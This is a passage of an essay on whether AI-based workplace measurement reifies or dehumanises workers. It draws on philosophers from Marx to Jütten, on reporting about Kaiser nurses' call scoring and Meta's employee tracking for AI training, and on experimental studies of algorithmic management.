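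How much weight pride deserves depends on how much it burdens other people. A patient shouldn't have to accept a missed adenoma so that the endoscopist can feel like a craftsman. If Ruth's own letters are as good as the program's, letting her write them takes the insurer some time but leaves the policyholder no worse off.

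## What does it mean to say that AI turns workers into things?

Ruth could keep all her skills and her manager could still see her as a 71. Philosophers call this reification, but they disagree about what the word covers. Jütten (2010) notes in *What is Reification?* that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin found 21 meanings for it, about half of them in one book by Lukács. The four versions that matter most here are those of Marx, Lukács, Axel Honneth and Jütten himself. Nearly every paid job involves reification on Marx's version, but hardly any does on Honneth's. The objection that AI turns workers into things is most convincing when workers can't question or change how their employer measures them, but it is weak as an objection to measuring work at all.

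### Marx: relations between people that look like facts about things

Suppose a coat sells for the price of forty loaves of bread. In *Capital*, Marx argued that this reflects a relation between people, namely how much of a baker's work counts as equal to a given amount of a tailor's. The tailor and the baker never meet to agree on a rate and see only prices, so the relation looks like a fact about coats and bread. It takes what Marx called "the fantastic form of a relation between things", a phrase Lukács (1923) quotes in *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat*.

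If coats become cheaper, the tailor experiences the change much like bad weather. She may predict it and even profit from it, but she can't alter it on her own, although it consists only of what other people make and buy.

Reification is different from cruelty. A medieval serf who owed his lord three days' work a week was worse off than the tailor, but he could see whom he worked for. Lukács remarked that Roman mine-owners exploited their slaves without limit long before anyone organised work by precise calculation.

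The argument also applies to employees, because they sell their capacity to work. Ruth's salary therefore looks like the price of a thing she owns. That was true before her employer bought any software, and it would still be true if the employer scrapped it. On Marx's version, reification would end only if people mainly produced things for use instead of for sale.

### Lukács: personal qualities as errors

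Lukács combined Marx's argument with the sociologist Max Weber's account of how modern institutions come to run on calculation. He described what happens to the worker roughly as follows:

1. Employers divide the work into small, repeatable operations, so the worker loses contact with the finished product.
2. They calculate how long each operation should take. This used to be a rough average based on experience, but now the worker meets it as a fixed quota.
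3. Anything personal about the worker becomes a deviation from the calculation. In Lukács' words, "human qualities and idiosyncrasies" come to look like "mere sources of error".
4. The worker no longer directs the work, and watches a process that seems to run by its own laws. Lukács called this attitude "contemplative", by which he meant passive, not thoughtful.

Ruth's call with a newly bereaved policyholder is a good example of the third step. She is kind to the caller and stays on the phone for twenty minutes, which the insurer's software records as sixteen minutes over the limit.

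Lukács also wrote that Taylor's method went beyond timing people's movements and reached into the worker's "soul", because it separated psychological traits from the whole person and turned them into "statistically viable concepts". This was something of an exaggeration in 1923, since Taylor mostly studied hands and tools, but it is a fair description of software that rates how kind someone sounds.

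As Honneth (2005) explains in *Reification*, Lukács thought that everybody in a capitalist society learns to see themselves and others as things, so nobody intends it and it isn't a moral offence. He would not blame Ruth's manager, who is as much a product of the system as Ruth. Pointing this out to them wouldn't end it. Lukács expected reification to end when the working class understood that "social facts are not objects but relations between men", and overthrew capitalism.

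Honneth, a German philosopher, raises two good objections to Lukács. Lukács blamed buying and selling for the whole change, but never properly explained how a habit learned in markets spreads to courts and government offices. He also used one word for selfishness, emotional detachment and an ordinary interest in earning money, which are different things. Soviet factories are another problem for his account, because they used Taylor's methods of calculation even after a revolution had removed the capitalists.

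### Honneth and Jütten: forgetting that someone is a person

Honneth wanted a version of reification that did not condemn the whole modern economy. He argues that people must respond to someone as a person, which he calls recognition, before they can know facts about them. One of his arguments comes from psychology. At about nine months, babies start to point things out to a parent and watch how the parent reacts, and some psychologists think they can do this only because they are already emotionally attached. Another comes from the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who argued that "I know you are in pain" expresses sympathy rather than reporting a discovery, and that a listener who doesn't react at all hasn't understood. Recognition needn't be friendly, since you can hate people and still respond to them as people.

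Reification is then "forgetfulness of recognition", in a phrase that Jütten quotes. It can come from prejudice, or from pursuing a goal so single-mindedly that you forget the people involved. Honneth's original example was a tennis player so keen to win that she forgets her opponent is her best friend. His critics disliked the example, and he replaced it with soldiers who come to treat civilians as lifeless objects.

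For Honneth, ordinary employment isn't reification, because the employer still sees the employee as a person with legal rights. He also accepts that detached calculation has "a perfectly legitimate place" in parts of life. Ruth's manager would reify her only by becoming so absorbed in Friday's figures as to forget that there is a person behind them. The manager could recover that recognition, since Honneth thinks it is never wholly lost. But Honneth agrees with Lukács that pointing out the problem isn't enough.

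Jütten argues that this account is inconsistent. Honneth holds that reification is literal, meaning that one person really takes another for a thing, and that it is not a recognisable moral wrong. Jütten can't find a case that meets both conditions. The tennis player knows that she has an opponent, because nobody can defeat a thing. Soldiers who humiliate civilians know that their victims are people, because a thing can't feel humiliated. Slavery may come close to treating people literally as things, but it is a recognisable moral wrong.

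He also objects that Honneth relies on facts about infants that would be much the same in any century. Such facts can't explain why reification is common in some societies and rare in others.

The charge of inconsistency is especially persuasive when applied to workplaces. An insurer that literally took Ruth for a thing would not give her a target, because targets, scores and reprimands work only on someone who cares about them.

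Jütten instead suggests that people treat each other *as if* they were things. They deal with others according to the attributes they find useful, and this seems so natural that nobody notices anything wrong. He thinks this is bad because it cuts people off from the institutions that shape their lives and makes the present arrangements look like the only possible ones. He describes this as a rough outline and admits that a full account would have to consider whether the gains in efficiency and wealth justify this treatment.

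| Version | When Ruth's job involves reification | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Marx | Whenever she sells her capacity to work for a wage | People produce for use, not for sale |
| Lukács | When her employer plans her work by calculation and treats her own qualities as deviations | Workers understand their position and overthrow capitalism |
| Honneth | Only if someone loses sight of her as a person | That person recovers the awareness |
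| Jütten | When people see her as a set of useful attributes and find this natural | She and others have a real say in how their institutions work |

Jütten's version is the most useful for judging software, because it depends partly on things a particular employer could change. We can't use Marx's or Lukács' version to tell a good insurer from a bad one.

### How a phone call becomes a score

Kaiser Permanente, a healthcare company that is the largest private employer in California, has nurses who advise patients by phone. Seven current and former nurses described the job in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026). Their account shows how a measurement can come to stand for a worker:

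1. Software records an activity. In this case it tracks nurses' calls.
2. Someone chooses one feature of the activity. A call can go well or badly in many ways, but its length is easy to compare with that of other calls.
3. Someone sets a target. The nurses say that it is 15 minutes, although calls with an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more.
4. The employer compares each nurse's results with the target. According to the nurses, call times affect a monthly performance score.
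5. A manager makes a decision. Nurses who go over 15 minutes say that they routinely face criticism or a performance evaluation meeting.

Workers start to be treated as things when people forget that somebody chose to judge calls by their length and set the limit at 15 minutes. Recording the call does not have this effect on its own. When a manager meets with a nurse who went over the limit, they discuss why she was slow, but not why length matters or who chose 15 minutes. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, has accompanied colleagues to meetings where the manager found that the worker had done everything right except stay under the limit.

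Sanchez once spent more than an hour on the phone with a suicidal man because she had to wait for the police to reach him. She thought the call could throw off her average for weeks, though one call probably wouldn't change a monthly average much. If a nurse takes 500 calls a month, averaging 14 minutes each, a single 65-minute call raises the average by about six seconds. But the nurses say that managers also question individual calls, and a nurse who isn't sure how the score works has to guess how much an extra half hour will count against her.

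Another nurse wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just learned that she had terminal cancer, but held back for fear of a lower score and a reprimand. A third, Pa Vue, lost marks for repeating advice to a patient whose symptoms made her suspect a heart problem, though a careful nurse might well repeat such advice deliberately. The impulse to comfort and the repeated advice are close to what Lukács meant by sources of error.

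The nurses say that Kaiser also began testing an AI tool in the summer of 2024 to rate their empathy and tone of voice. One nurse said that it "would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses petitioned against it, and the test ended that November, though union representatives heard that managers might bring it back. The tool fits Lukács' remark about the soul better than anything Taylor did. A nurse's empathy is part of how she deals with a particular patient, and the tool turned it into a quantity that managers could use to compare her with other nurses.

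Kaiser rejects much of this. A spokesperson told The Markup that the company neither judges staff by average call time nor enforces targets for call length, and that its tools support quality assurance under human oversight. The company declined to answer questions about the empathy tool. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, because the nurses' union was about to negotiate a new contract covering 25,000 nurses, and several of the nurses interviewed represent the union. Both could also be telling the truth, if managers ask nurses about long calls without formally judging them by their average. Seeing the scoring rules would settle the matter, but Kaiser says it does not share details of its internal systems.

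Even if the nurses are right about everything, Kaiser may not have reified them, and on Honneth's account it probably hasn't. A manager who calls in a nurse, with her union representative, and asks her to explain herself is treating her as a person, even if the manager doesn't trust her much. And the nurse who held back from comforting the woman with cancer was painfully aware that she was speaking to a person.

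Jütten thinks that reification goes unnoticed because it seems natural, but the Kaiser nurses have noticed it, and they have petitioned and picketed. Their complaints are good evidence of pressure to see themselves as scores, but also evidence that the pressure has not fully worked. On his account, the clearest victim would be a nurse who regards a 15-minute call as a good call and wouldn't think of complaining. Researchers who only collect complaints would miss her. They could instead ask nurses to judge recordings of calls without knowing their length, then tell them the length and see whether their judgments change.

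### When the work itself becomes training data

Meta, which owns Facebook, recorded its staff for a different purpose: to teach its AI models how people use computers. *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the company began installing software on its US employees' computers in April 2026. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta's models still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, among other things, and a memo told employees that they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

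Meta said it would not use the data to assess anybody's performance. If so, the Kaiser nurses' complaint doesn't apply, because there was no target, no score and no manager asking questions. An older idea from Lukács fits better. He wrote that under capitalism a man's own activity becomes "something objective and independent of him" that ends up controlling him. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct, review and improve them. An employee could therefore end up supervising, or competing with, a system that had learned from her.

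Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* compares Meta's programme to Taylor's methods and argues that people who used to build the machine "have now become raw materials for it". The comparison is only partly right. Taylor's machinists had knowledge that gave them bargaining power, and they lost that power when he wrote the knowledge down. Clicking on a dropdown menu takes little skill, so an engineer gives up very little when her employer records her doing it.

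Corrections are more valuable because, when an engineer overrules an agent, the record contains some of her judgement. Ruth's edits give her insurer the same kind of record. Bosworth wanted agents to see "where we felt the need to intervene" so they would do better next time.

Meta's employees objected mostly on other grounds. Their *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* said that no company should be able to exploit employees by "nonconsensually extracting their data" to train AI. It warned that the software would inevitably collect health information and other private data, and complained that executives could opt out. When an ordinary employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that there was no way to do so on a work laptop. In May, flyers calling the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several American offices, according to The Next Web's *Meta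 employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026).

The protests won partial pauses and exemptions, which Meta was offering by the time 1,500 people had signed the petition, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. Employees could stop the tracking for up to 30 minutes while doing something sensitive. Meta paused the whole programme only after a security failure. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 22 June that Meta had let the entire company see sensitive data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes a security notice about 45,000 tables of employee data, including private conversations and performance records. Meta said it had no indication that anyone had accessed the data improperly.

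The programme was still suspended in mid-September, when the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. It has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

An optional programme would answer the complaint about consent, at least formally. Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* doubts that employees can freely agree to take part while their company is cutting a tenth of its workforce, as Meta was. Even free consent would not have satisfied Lukács, because the workers he described had also agreed to sell their labour.

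Meta could reply that it already pays for its employees' work. Companies have long kept the letters, code and case files their staff produce and used them to train recruits. Tech Policy Press compares the employees to writers and artists whose work trained AI without permission, but it concedes that the cases differ. A novelist usually starts out owning the novel, whereas an employer normally owns what its staff write at work.

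That reply is strong for finished work but weaker for recordings of how someone did it. An engineer who agreed a salary five years ago knew that Meta would own her code. She had no reason to expect it to want her hesitations, her typing mistakes and the order in which she opened windows on her computer as well, so neither side considered them when agreeing her pay. A bonus for taking part might fix that. But it wouldn't help an engineer who doesn't want a permanent record of how she works, and she could object to that record even if Meta guaranteed her job for life.

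### Doesn't every employer measure people?

Any contract that pays by the hour treats one hour as equal to another. Marx complained, in a passage that Lukács quotes, that the clock measures two workers as accurately as it measures two locomotives. "Time is everything, man is nothing," he wrote. But workers often want their employer to measure them by the clock and disregard who they are. A woman who claims equal pay may argue that an hour of her work is worth the same as an hour of a male colleague's. A cleaner who claims unpaid overtime relies on a record of hours.

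Records can also protect people from favouritism. Before Ruth's insurer bought its software, her manager could have given the easy claims to a friend and then praised the friend for being quick. Ruth might have suspected this for years without being able to prove it. A log of who handled which claims, and how difficult they were, would give her evidence.

Measurement can also prove overwork. The Kaiser nurses say they used to have about ten minutes after a call to finish their notes or collect themselves, and now typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy. Phone system logs could show whether that is true, which would help the nurses as long as they could see the results.

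Lukács could reply that workers need these protections only because their employers already treat labour as a quantity. He may be right, but this doesn't help anyone decide which records an insurer should keep next year. His version of the objection also counts against the courts and offices that would enforce a worker's rights, because they too rely on general rules and predictable results.

Jütten's version fits these examples better. People are less likely to mistake a number for a fact of nature if they helped to choose it and have seen it change. Suppose Ruth could find out why she got a 71 and have the score corrected after a week of difficult claims, and that she and her colleagues had a say in whether the timer should allow four minutes or ten. The insurer would still record just as much, but the charge of reification would mostly fail. Ruth might still object that the work was too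 fast or the monitoring too intrusive, but those are separate complaints.

### What AI adds

Many of the Kaiser nurses' complaints have little to do with AI. Kaiser could enforce a 15-minute limit without AI, and it was already facing criticism in 2002 for paying bonuses to call-centre workers who kept their calls short, though nurses weren't paid these bonuses.

AI can score qualities that only a human listener could judge before. A supervisor who wanted to know whether a nurse sounded kind had to listen to her calls, and could do so for only a small share of them. Software can rate every call. Nurses may regard some of the qualities being scored as part of their character, and a low mark for empathy is more hurtful than a low mark for speed.

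These scores can also be harder to dispute. A nurse who thinks 15 minutes is too short can say so, and everyone understands her. But if a program trained on thousands of recordings gives her 62 for empathy, there may be no rule to argue with, and her manager may be unable to explain the result. Debru Carthan, who sits on a union committee on AI at Kaiser, worried that the tone detector could discriminate against nurses from different cultures. A nurse could hardly show this without seeing everyone else's scores as well as her own.

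The other difference is that an AI model can do the work it has learned from, whereas Taylor's rules still needed a machinist to carry them out. Marx described products of labour that seem to have a life of their own, which until recently was mostly a figure of speech. If Meta's agents learn a task from recordings of the company's engineers, Meta can run the agents without those engineers.

AI could also make measurement less crude. A timer gives the same reading whether a nurse is chatting or keeping a suicidal man on the line until the police arrive. A current language model could almost certainly distinguish the two from the transcript and mark the hour as well spent. Ruth's insurer could do the same with the call from the bereaved policyholder. Whether the nurses should welcome this depends on what bothered them. Better software would address the complaint that the AI, a tool from 2024,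 graded people wrongly. But Vue told The Markup that she accepts AI when it benefits patients, and that Kaiser wanted to monitor empathy to raise productivity and cut costs. More accurate software would not satisfy her, because it might only make Kaiser better at that.

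## Does management by AI dehumanise people, and how would we know?

People who imagine an AI deciding on their promotion expect to feel more like an object than if a human manager decided. Experiments in which people actually worked for an AI manager have had mixed results, and few included direct questions about dehumanisation. Experiments cannot settle whether an employer can dehumanise people who do not feel that anything is wrong.

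The claim that management by AI dehumanises workers can mean three things, and each needs different evidence:

- Workers feel that their employer treats them as less than human. Researchers can ask them.
- Other people, such as customers and colleagues, come to see the workers as less than human. Researchers have to study those other people.
- The employer wrongs the workers, whatever anyone feels. Supporting this takes an argument about what employers owe people.

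### People as machines, people as animals

*Organizational Dehumanization, Perceived Stress, and Patient Depersonalization in French Nurses* (Mollet, Zerhouni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the psychologist Nick Haslam's distinction between two ways of denying someone's humanity. Mechanistic dehumanisation means denying that a person has warmth, curiosity or emotional responses, so that they seem like a machine. Animalistic dehumanisation means denying that a person has culture, reason or morality, so that they seem like an animal or a child. An employer who times Ruth's calls and never asks what they were about is dehumanising her mechanistically, while one who assumes that adjusters will idle unless somebody watches their screens comes closer to animalistic dehumanisation.

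Research on AI at work mostly concerns the mechanistic form of dehumanisation. In the usual questionnaire on organisational dehumanisation, employees rate how strongly they agree with 11 statements, such as "My organization treats me as if I were an object". Researchers then average the answers.

The score can include worries other than dehumanisation. Qiu, Cheng and Yi (2026), in *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees*, quote a statement from their version of the questionnaire that the employer would not hesitate to replace the person with new technology if a machine could do the work. Ruth could agree with that only because she expects to lose her job. The questionnaire may also miss a worker who feels that her employer treats her like a naughty child.

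People objectify each other at work even without AI. Belmi and Schroeder (2020), in *Human “Resources”?*, ran seven studies with 2,712 participants. In one, participants objectified people pictured at work, for example in an office, more than the same people pictured somewhere like a coffee shop. Working adults who reported on their interactions during the day also objectified others more at work. Belmi and Schroeder attribute this to the habit of weighing up what each person can do for you, and participants objectified others less when prompted to think less in this way. They add that being useful can be pleasant. A worker may, for example, be flattered when colleagues seek her out only because she knows about water stains. An AI manager should therefore be compared with a human manager, who will also sometimes treat staff as tools.

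### Do workers feel dehumanised?

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Human Resource Management (HRM)* (Shin, Choi and Kim, 2025) reports three online experiments in which people imagined an AI or a human manager deciding on their promotion or reviewing their performance. Nearly 700 people took part, according to CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?*. In all three experiments, those who imagined an AI manager felt more dehumanised by the organisation and were keener to leave. They also felt less committed to the company and more inclined to punish it, for instance by warning others not to work there.

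The effect was stronger when the imaginary company had a collaborative culture. Choi explains that the use of AI in such a company can feel like a betrayal. This suggests that people judge an AI manager partly by what their employer had led them to expect.

Bankins, Formosa and colleagues give a better idea of the size of the effect in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022). They asked 446 North American workers to imagine decisions about hiring, training, bonuses, work allocation, promotion and dismissal. Each read up to three descriptions, which varied in whether an AI or a manager decided and whether the news was good or bad. The data behind the decision stayed the same.

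| Decision | Feeling of being treated as an object or machine (1 to 5) | Feeling of being treated with dignity and respect (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, bad news | 3.62 | 2.92 |
| AI, good news | 3.42 | 3.29 |
| Human, bad news | 3.05 | 3.06 |
| Human, good news | 2.53 | 3.88 |

On the first measure, the gap between AI and human was large, at about 0.6 of a standard deviation for bad news and 0.9 for good news. People felt more dehumanised by good news from an AI than by bad news from a human. On the second measure, however, people felt more respected by an AI giving good news than by a human giving bad news, and when the news was bad, there was no detectable difference between the AI and the human.

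The wording may explain some of this. One statement on the first measure was that the AI "is treating me as if I were an object". Someone who thinks software can't see anybody as a person could agree with this as a description, without minding much. About 13% of the points people made in comments on AI decisions were that the AI had been neither fair nor unfair, or neither respectful nor disrespectful, compared with 2% to 3% in comments on human decisions.

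Qiu and colleagues surveyed 223 employees aged 45 or over at Chinese banks, insurers and securities firms that scored their staff with software. They surveyed them three times, about a month apart. Employees who reported more evaluation by algorithms also reported more dehumanisation a month later, with a correlation of 0.43.

The averages in this study are strange, however. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the average answer about being evaluated by algorithms was 1.95, although the researchers had recruited only people whom algorithms evaluated. The average for having a proactive personality was 1.73, so these employees apparently denied that they look for better ways to do things. If the answers on algorithmic evaluation were scored backwards, correcting them would reverse the correlation, and more evaluation by algorithms would go with less dehumanisation.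 Nothing in the paper confirms such an error, but the result is weak evidence until the averages are explained. Even if the scores are correct, the average for dehumanisation was 2.09, so the typical employee disagreed that their employer treated them as a tool.

### Working for a real AI manager

People who imagine being managed by AI probably exaggerate the harm. *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) points out that people tend to overestimate how badly a change will upset them and for how long. Most people also know AI managers only from news coverage, which is largely negative. Someone who can't tell how they would feel may answer an easier question instead, such as whether they like the idea now.

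Studies of workplaces that already use AI managers tend to be more favourable to them, but these studies can understate workers' objections. Workers may fear that their boss can see their answers, and those who hated the system may have left. The studies also often lack a comparison with similar workers under a human manager.

Dong and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They hired 504 workers to complete a personality test with 100 questions. Either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether each worker had taken the test seriously, and those judged serious would get a $1.30 bonus. The next day 363 workers came back for the result, which Dong and colleagues had deliberately made wrong for half of them. Workers who had taken the test seriously but were denied the bonus thought this unfair,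 but no more so when an algorithm had judged them. The type of judge also made no significant difference to workers' effort, enjoyment, sense of choice or willingness to do similar work again. For most of these outcomes, the data were at least 14 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

By contrast, 66% of the 488 British people whom the same researchers surveyed disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

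The experiment is good evidence that people don't react badly to every algorithm that judges them. But the human manager was a researcher the workers never met, who applied the same fixed criteria as the algorithm. Ruth's manager used to talk to her and could ask about a slow week. Workers have much less to lose when an algorithm replaces a stranger who only applies a checklist. The workers in the experiment also answered questions about fairness and motivation, not about feeling like an object.

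Two other experiments with real tasks did find harm. In *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-3 to build a manager that told people to think up names for a coffee shop and then scored their ideas. According to Darden, Raveendhran's business school, everyone went through the same process, but the researchers told one group that the manager was human and the other that it was an AI. People who thought they had an AI manager felt that it treated them with less politeness, dignity and respect. Because only the label differed, the software's behaviour can't explain the result. Both groups still described the experience as positive overall.

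In the other experiment, reported in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity that tackles hunger. Having AI instead of people evaluate the messages reduced effort by 11% to 14% among the less committed volunteers. Lower effort harms the charity, but these volunteers could have tried less hard because they doubted that an AI can judge a moving message, without feeling dehumanised.

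All of these encounters were short, but Ruth gets a score every Friday for years. She might get used to it, or the small slights might add up.

A large insurer could find out by introducing its timer and score in some offices before others, in random order. Outside researchers could survey staff anonymously before the change, six months later and two years later, and follow up the people who quit. In a third group of offices, human supervisors should enforce the same four-minute limit without the software, so that researchers can tell whether staff object to the AI or to the limit itself.

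### When workers prefer an algorithm

Some workers would prefer an algorithm to their current manager. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people valued AI's consistency and impartiality, particularly when they expected a human manager to be biased. Jago and colleagues cite research in which people preferred to have an algorithm track their behaviour at work because they felt a human would judge them.

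The workers in Bankins and colleagues' study also worried more about human bias than about AI bias. One wrote that people "will sometimes play favorites regardless of the data". Concerns about bias made up only 2.5% of the points people made about human decisions and 0.6% of those about AI decisions. The same reasoning should apply to a manager who bullies staff, although these studies mostly concern bias.

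Haslam's distinction between animalistic and mechanistic dehumanisation helps to explain the preference. A racist manager may see some staff as less rational or less civilised than others, which is animalistic dehumanisation. A timer treats all staff as machines, which may well be an improvement for those the manager despises.

They could also be mistaken about the software. Amazon built a recruitment algorithm that systematically marked down women's applications, though the company allegedly never used it. Because a biased program may look neutral, its bias can be harder to notice than that of a manager whose remarks give him away.

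### How other people see the workers

Workers expect an AI manager to lower their standing. In three of their studies, Jago and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much status a job would give them in other people's eyes.

| Participants | Status with a human manager | Status with an AI manager | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 229 full-time workers, about their own jobs | 5.14 | 4.67 | 0.35 |
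| 203 people without full-time work, about remote data jobs | 4.69 | 4.21 | 0.45 |
| 203 people, about an imaginary job rating social media posts | 4.21 | 3.92 | 0.28 |

The last difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). The participants were also predicting other people's opinions, and their predictions might have been wrong. In a fourth study, however, people did attribute lower status to others who had an AI manager.

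Jago and colleagues' explanation is that people assume AI can manage only simple work, so they take an AI manager as a sign that the job is simple. People who see Ruth's timer may therefore conclude that her employer has de-skilled her job, even if it hasn't. The assumption about AI should weaken as AI takes on harder work, and the loss of status may weaken with it.

Low status is different from dehumanisation, since people can look down on someone's job without doubting that the person has feelings. The prospect of being managed by an algorithm also did not deter everyone, as 51% of participants in the second study asked for such jobs when they could choose which real job adverts to see.

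Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, come closer to testing whether people see workers as less human, although they studied consumers, not managers. They found that people attribute something like a human mind to a machine that seems to have emotions and social skills. People still judge the machine to be less human than a person, but they then see employees as less human too, closer to how they see the machine, and treat the employees worse.

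The effect was weaker when the machine could do things no human can, because people then saw it as a contrast to humans. It was also weaker when the machine seemed able to think but not to feel. If Kim and McGill are right, a chatbot that tells policyholders it is sorry for their loss could harm Ruth more than one that just looks up their policy. Her timer shouldn't have this effect, because nobody mistakes it for a person.

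### Do workers pass it on to colleagues and patients?

An AI manager may also change how workers see each other. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 3,153 participants. It concludes that people managed by algorithms are less motivated to help others because they come to see others more as objects.

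The most convincing of these studies, described in TUM's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024) by the same researchers, measured what people did. The researchers paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company, with either an algorithm or a person guiding and evaluating each worker. When asked to advise others on writing slogans, the workers managed by the algorithm gave about 20% less advice, and it was of lower quality. Their own slogans were about as good as the other workers', so an employer who checked only the slogans would have missed the problem.

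Giving less advice doesn't prove that the workers saw their peers as objects. Some may have thought that a company run by software wouldn't value the effort. But the loss of advice matters whatever the reason, especially to beginners like Tom, who learns partly from what Ruth chooses to tell him.

In another of the studies, people read about a workplace where software helped a manager either to evaluate performance or to plan schedules. Only evaluation reduced their willingness to help. This suggests that Ruth's weekly score is more likely to cause trouble than the software that picks her next claim. It also casts doubt on the popular remedy of having AI only assist a human manager. Choi expects this to make AI much less dehumanising, but Granulo and colleagues found that people were less willing to help even when a human manager did the evaluating with software. In a survey of logistics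 workers, the problem was smaller among those who regularly socialised with colleagues.

Some researchers think dehumanised staff go on to dehumanise the people they look after. Mollet and colleagues surveyed 291 French nurses in the summer of 2024. Nurses who felt more dehumanised by their employer also reported more depersonalisation, a detached and impersonal attitude towards patients. The correlation was 0.24, so each measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Stress explained only about 15% of the link.

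The researchers surveyed each nurse only once, so the results can't show whether detachment from patients came before or after a colder view of the employer. Nurses who have become detached from patients may come to see their employer more coldly, or a badly run ward may cause both. The researchers recruited nurses through social media, where unhappy ones may have been more likely to respond. They relied on nurses' own accounts of their attitudes, which don't show whether patients got worse care, and they didn't ask about AI.

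Detachment can also be a defence against stress. Mollet and colleagues cite a study in which nurses felt less stress when they saw patients as creatures of instinct, which is Haslam's animalistic form of dehumanisation. A performance target can also harm patients without changing how anyone sees them, as with the Kaiser nurse who held back from comforting a dying woman.

### Can an employer wrong people who feel fine?

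Workers' feelings are an unreliable guide to how well their employer treats them. In a 2025 experiment, Dong and colleagues hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. The manager was either a skilled human player, sometimes advised by an AI, or one of two AI systems.

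Human managers without AI advice paid players an average of 29 cents a round, close to the 28 cents that players would have earned based on their own ratings of their skill. An AI that followed rules based on human principles of evaluation paid 18 cents, but its players felt no less fairly treated or motivated than those under a human manager. A second AI, which had learned from people's ratings of recorded games, paid 11 cents, and its players felt less fairly treated and lost motivation.

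Dong and colleagues call this "silent exploitation". That may be too strong, because nobody knows what the players deserved, and the human managers may have been generous. The managers rated 46% of performances as advanced, while only 31% of players had claimed to be advanced. The rule-following AI gave that rating to 1%. The players also couldn't talk to each other, so they couldn't discover that others were earning more. But the experiment does show that an employer could underpay people through software and get no complaints. An employer who relied on a staff survey would miss the underpayment.

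Underpaying someone is unfair, but it isn't necessarily dehumanising. Fritts and Cabrera (2021), in *AI recruitment algorithms and the dehumanization problem*, offer an argument that is specifically about dehumanisation. They started from a 2019 survey in which human resources professionals named it as an ethical concern about hiring algorithms more often than they named bias. Fritts and Cabrera doubt that these professionals thought employers would regard applicants as subhuman. They take them to mean something milder, that the algorithm leaves humans out of the process. Leaving humans out isn't always wrong, since nobody minds a robot vacuuming the floor, so they need a reason why it matters in hiring. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

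1. Employers and employees have a real relationship with its own standards of behaviour, and employers have duties within it beyond making a profit. The same is true of employers and applicants.
2. People who choose an employee care about many things at once, and can't say exactly how much each one counts.
3. An algorithm works with values that a programmer gave it, and weighs them with a precision that human values don't have. Fritts and Cabrera call these values artificial.
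4. An algorithm therefore can't appreciate an applicant as a human would, and the relationship loses something that makes human relationships valuable.

They illustrate this with a dancer who has trained since childhood to audition for the New York City Ballet. While waiting her turn, she learns that the judges are going home and an algorithm will assess her instead. Even if she gets the job, the victory may feel hollow because her dancing didn't move anybody.

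The third step is weaker now, because a current language model can read an application and give an overall judgement without anyone having set a weight for each quality. Its reasons may be as hard to spell out as a human judge's. Human recruiters also often apply criteria that someone else chose, and one who skims hundreds of applications for a warehouse job may not appreciate any applicant in the way the dancer hoped for. The difference between ballet and ordinary jobs matters a great deal here, even though Fritts and Cabrera say it is only one of degree.

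A simpler version of the argument survives, which is that nobody at the ballet company wanted her. Better AI wouldn't resolve this objection, because it doesn't depend on how the algorithm works. But the example also relies on the dancer's disappointment. To test whether the company wrongs her regardless of how she feels, suppose she never finds out how she was chosen, and the company sends her a letter saying the judges loved her performance. She is delighted, but the company has clearly wronged her by lying. If the letter just offers her the job, it is much harder to say what she has lost. Whether people think she has lost something will depend on whether they value being chosen by another person or only want a fair assessment.

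Fritts and Cabrera accept that fairness may suffer if humans decide. Because the judges are human, they can be moved by her dancing, but they can also turn against her for looking like somebody they dislike. Fritts and Cabrera suggest that employers might use algorithms only to screen applicants and leave the later stages to people. This would suit the dancer if she got past the screening. But when a job has hundreds of applicants, most would be rejected at that stage without a human ever looking at their applications.

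## What have unions argued, and where do they disagree?

Most unions that have taken a position on AI want workers to have a say in how employers use it. They disagree about which uses employers should give up, and some back the AI industry because it gives their members work. Unions name de-skilling and dehumanisation in their documents, but their demands are often about jobs and pay.

### Skill, speed and dignity

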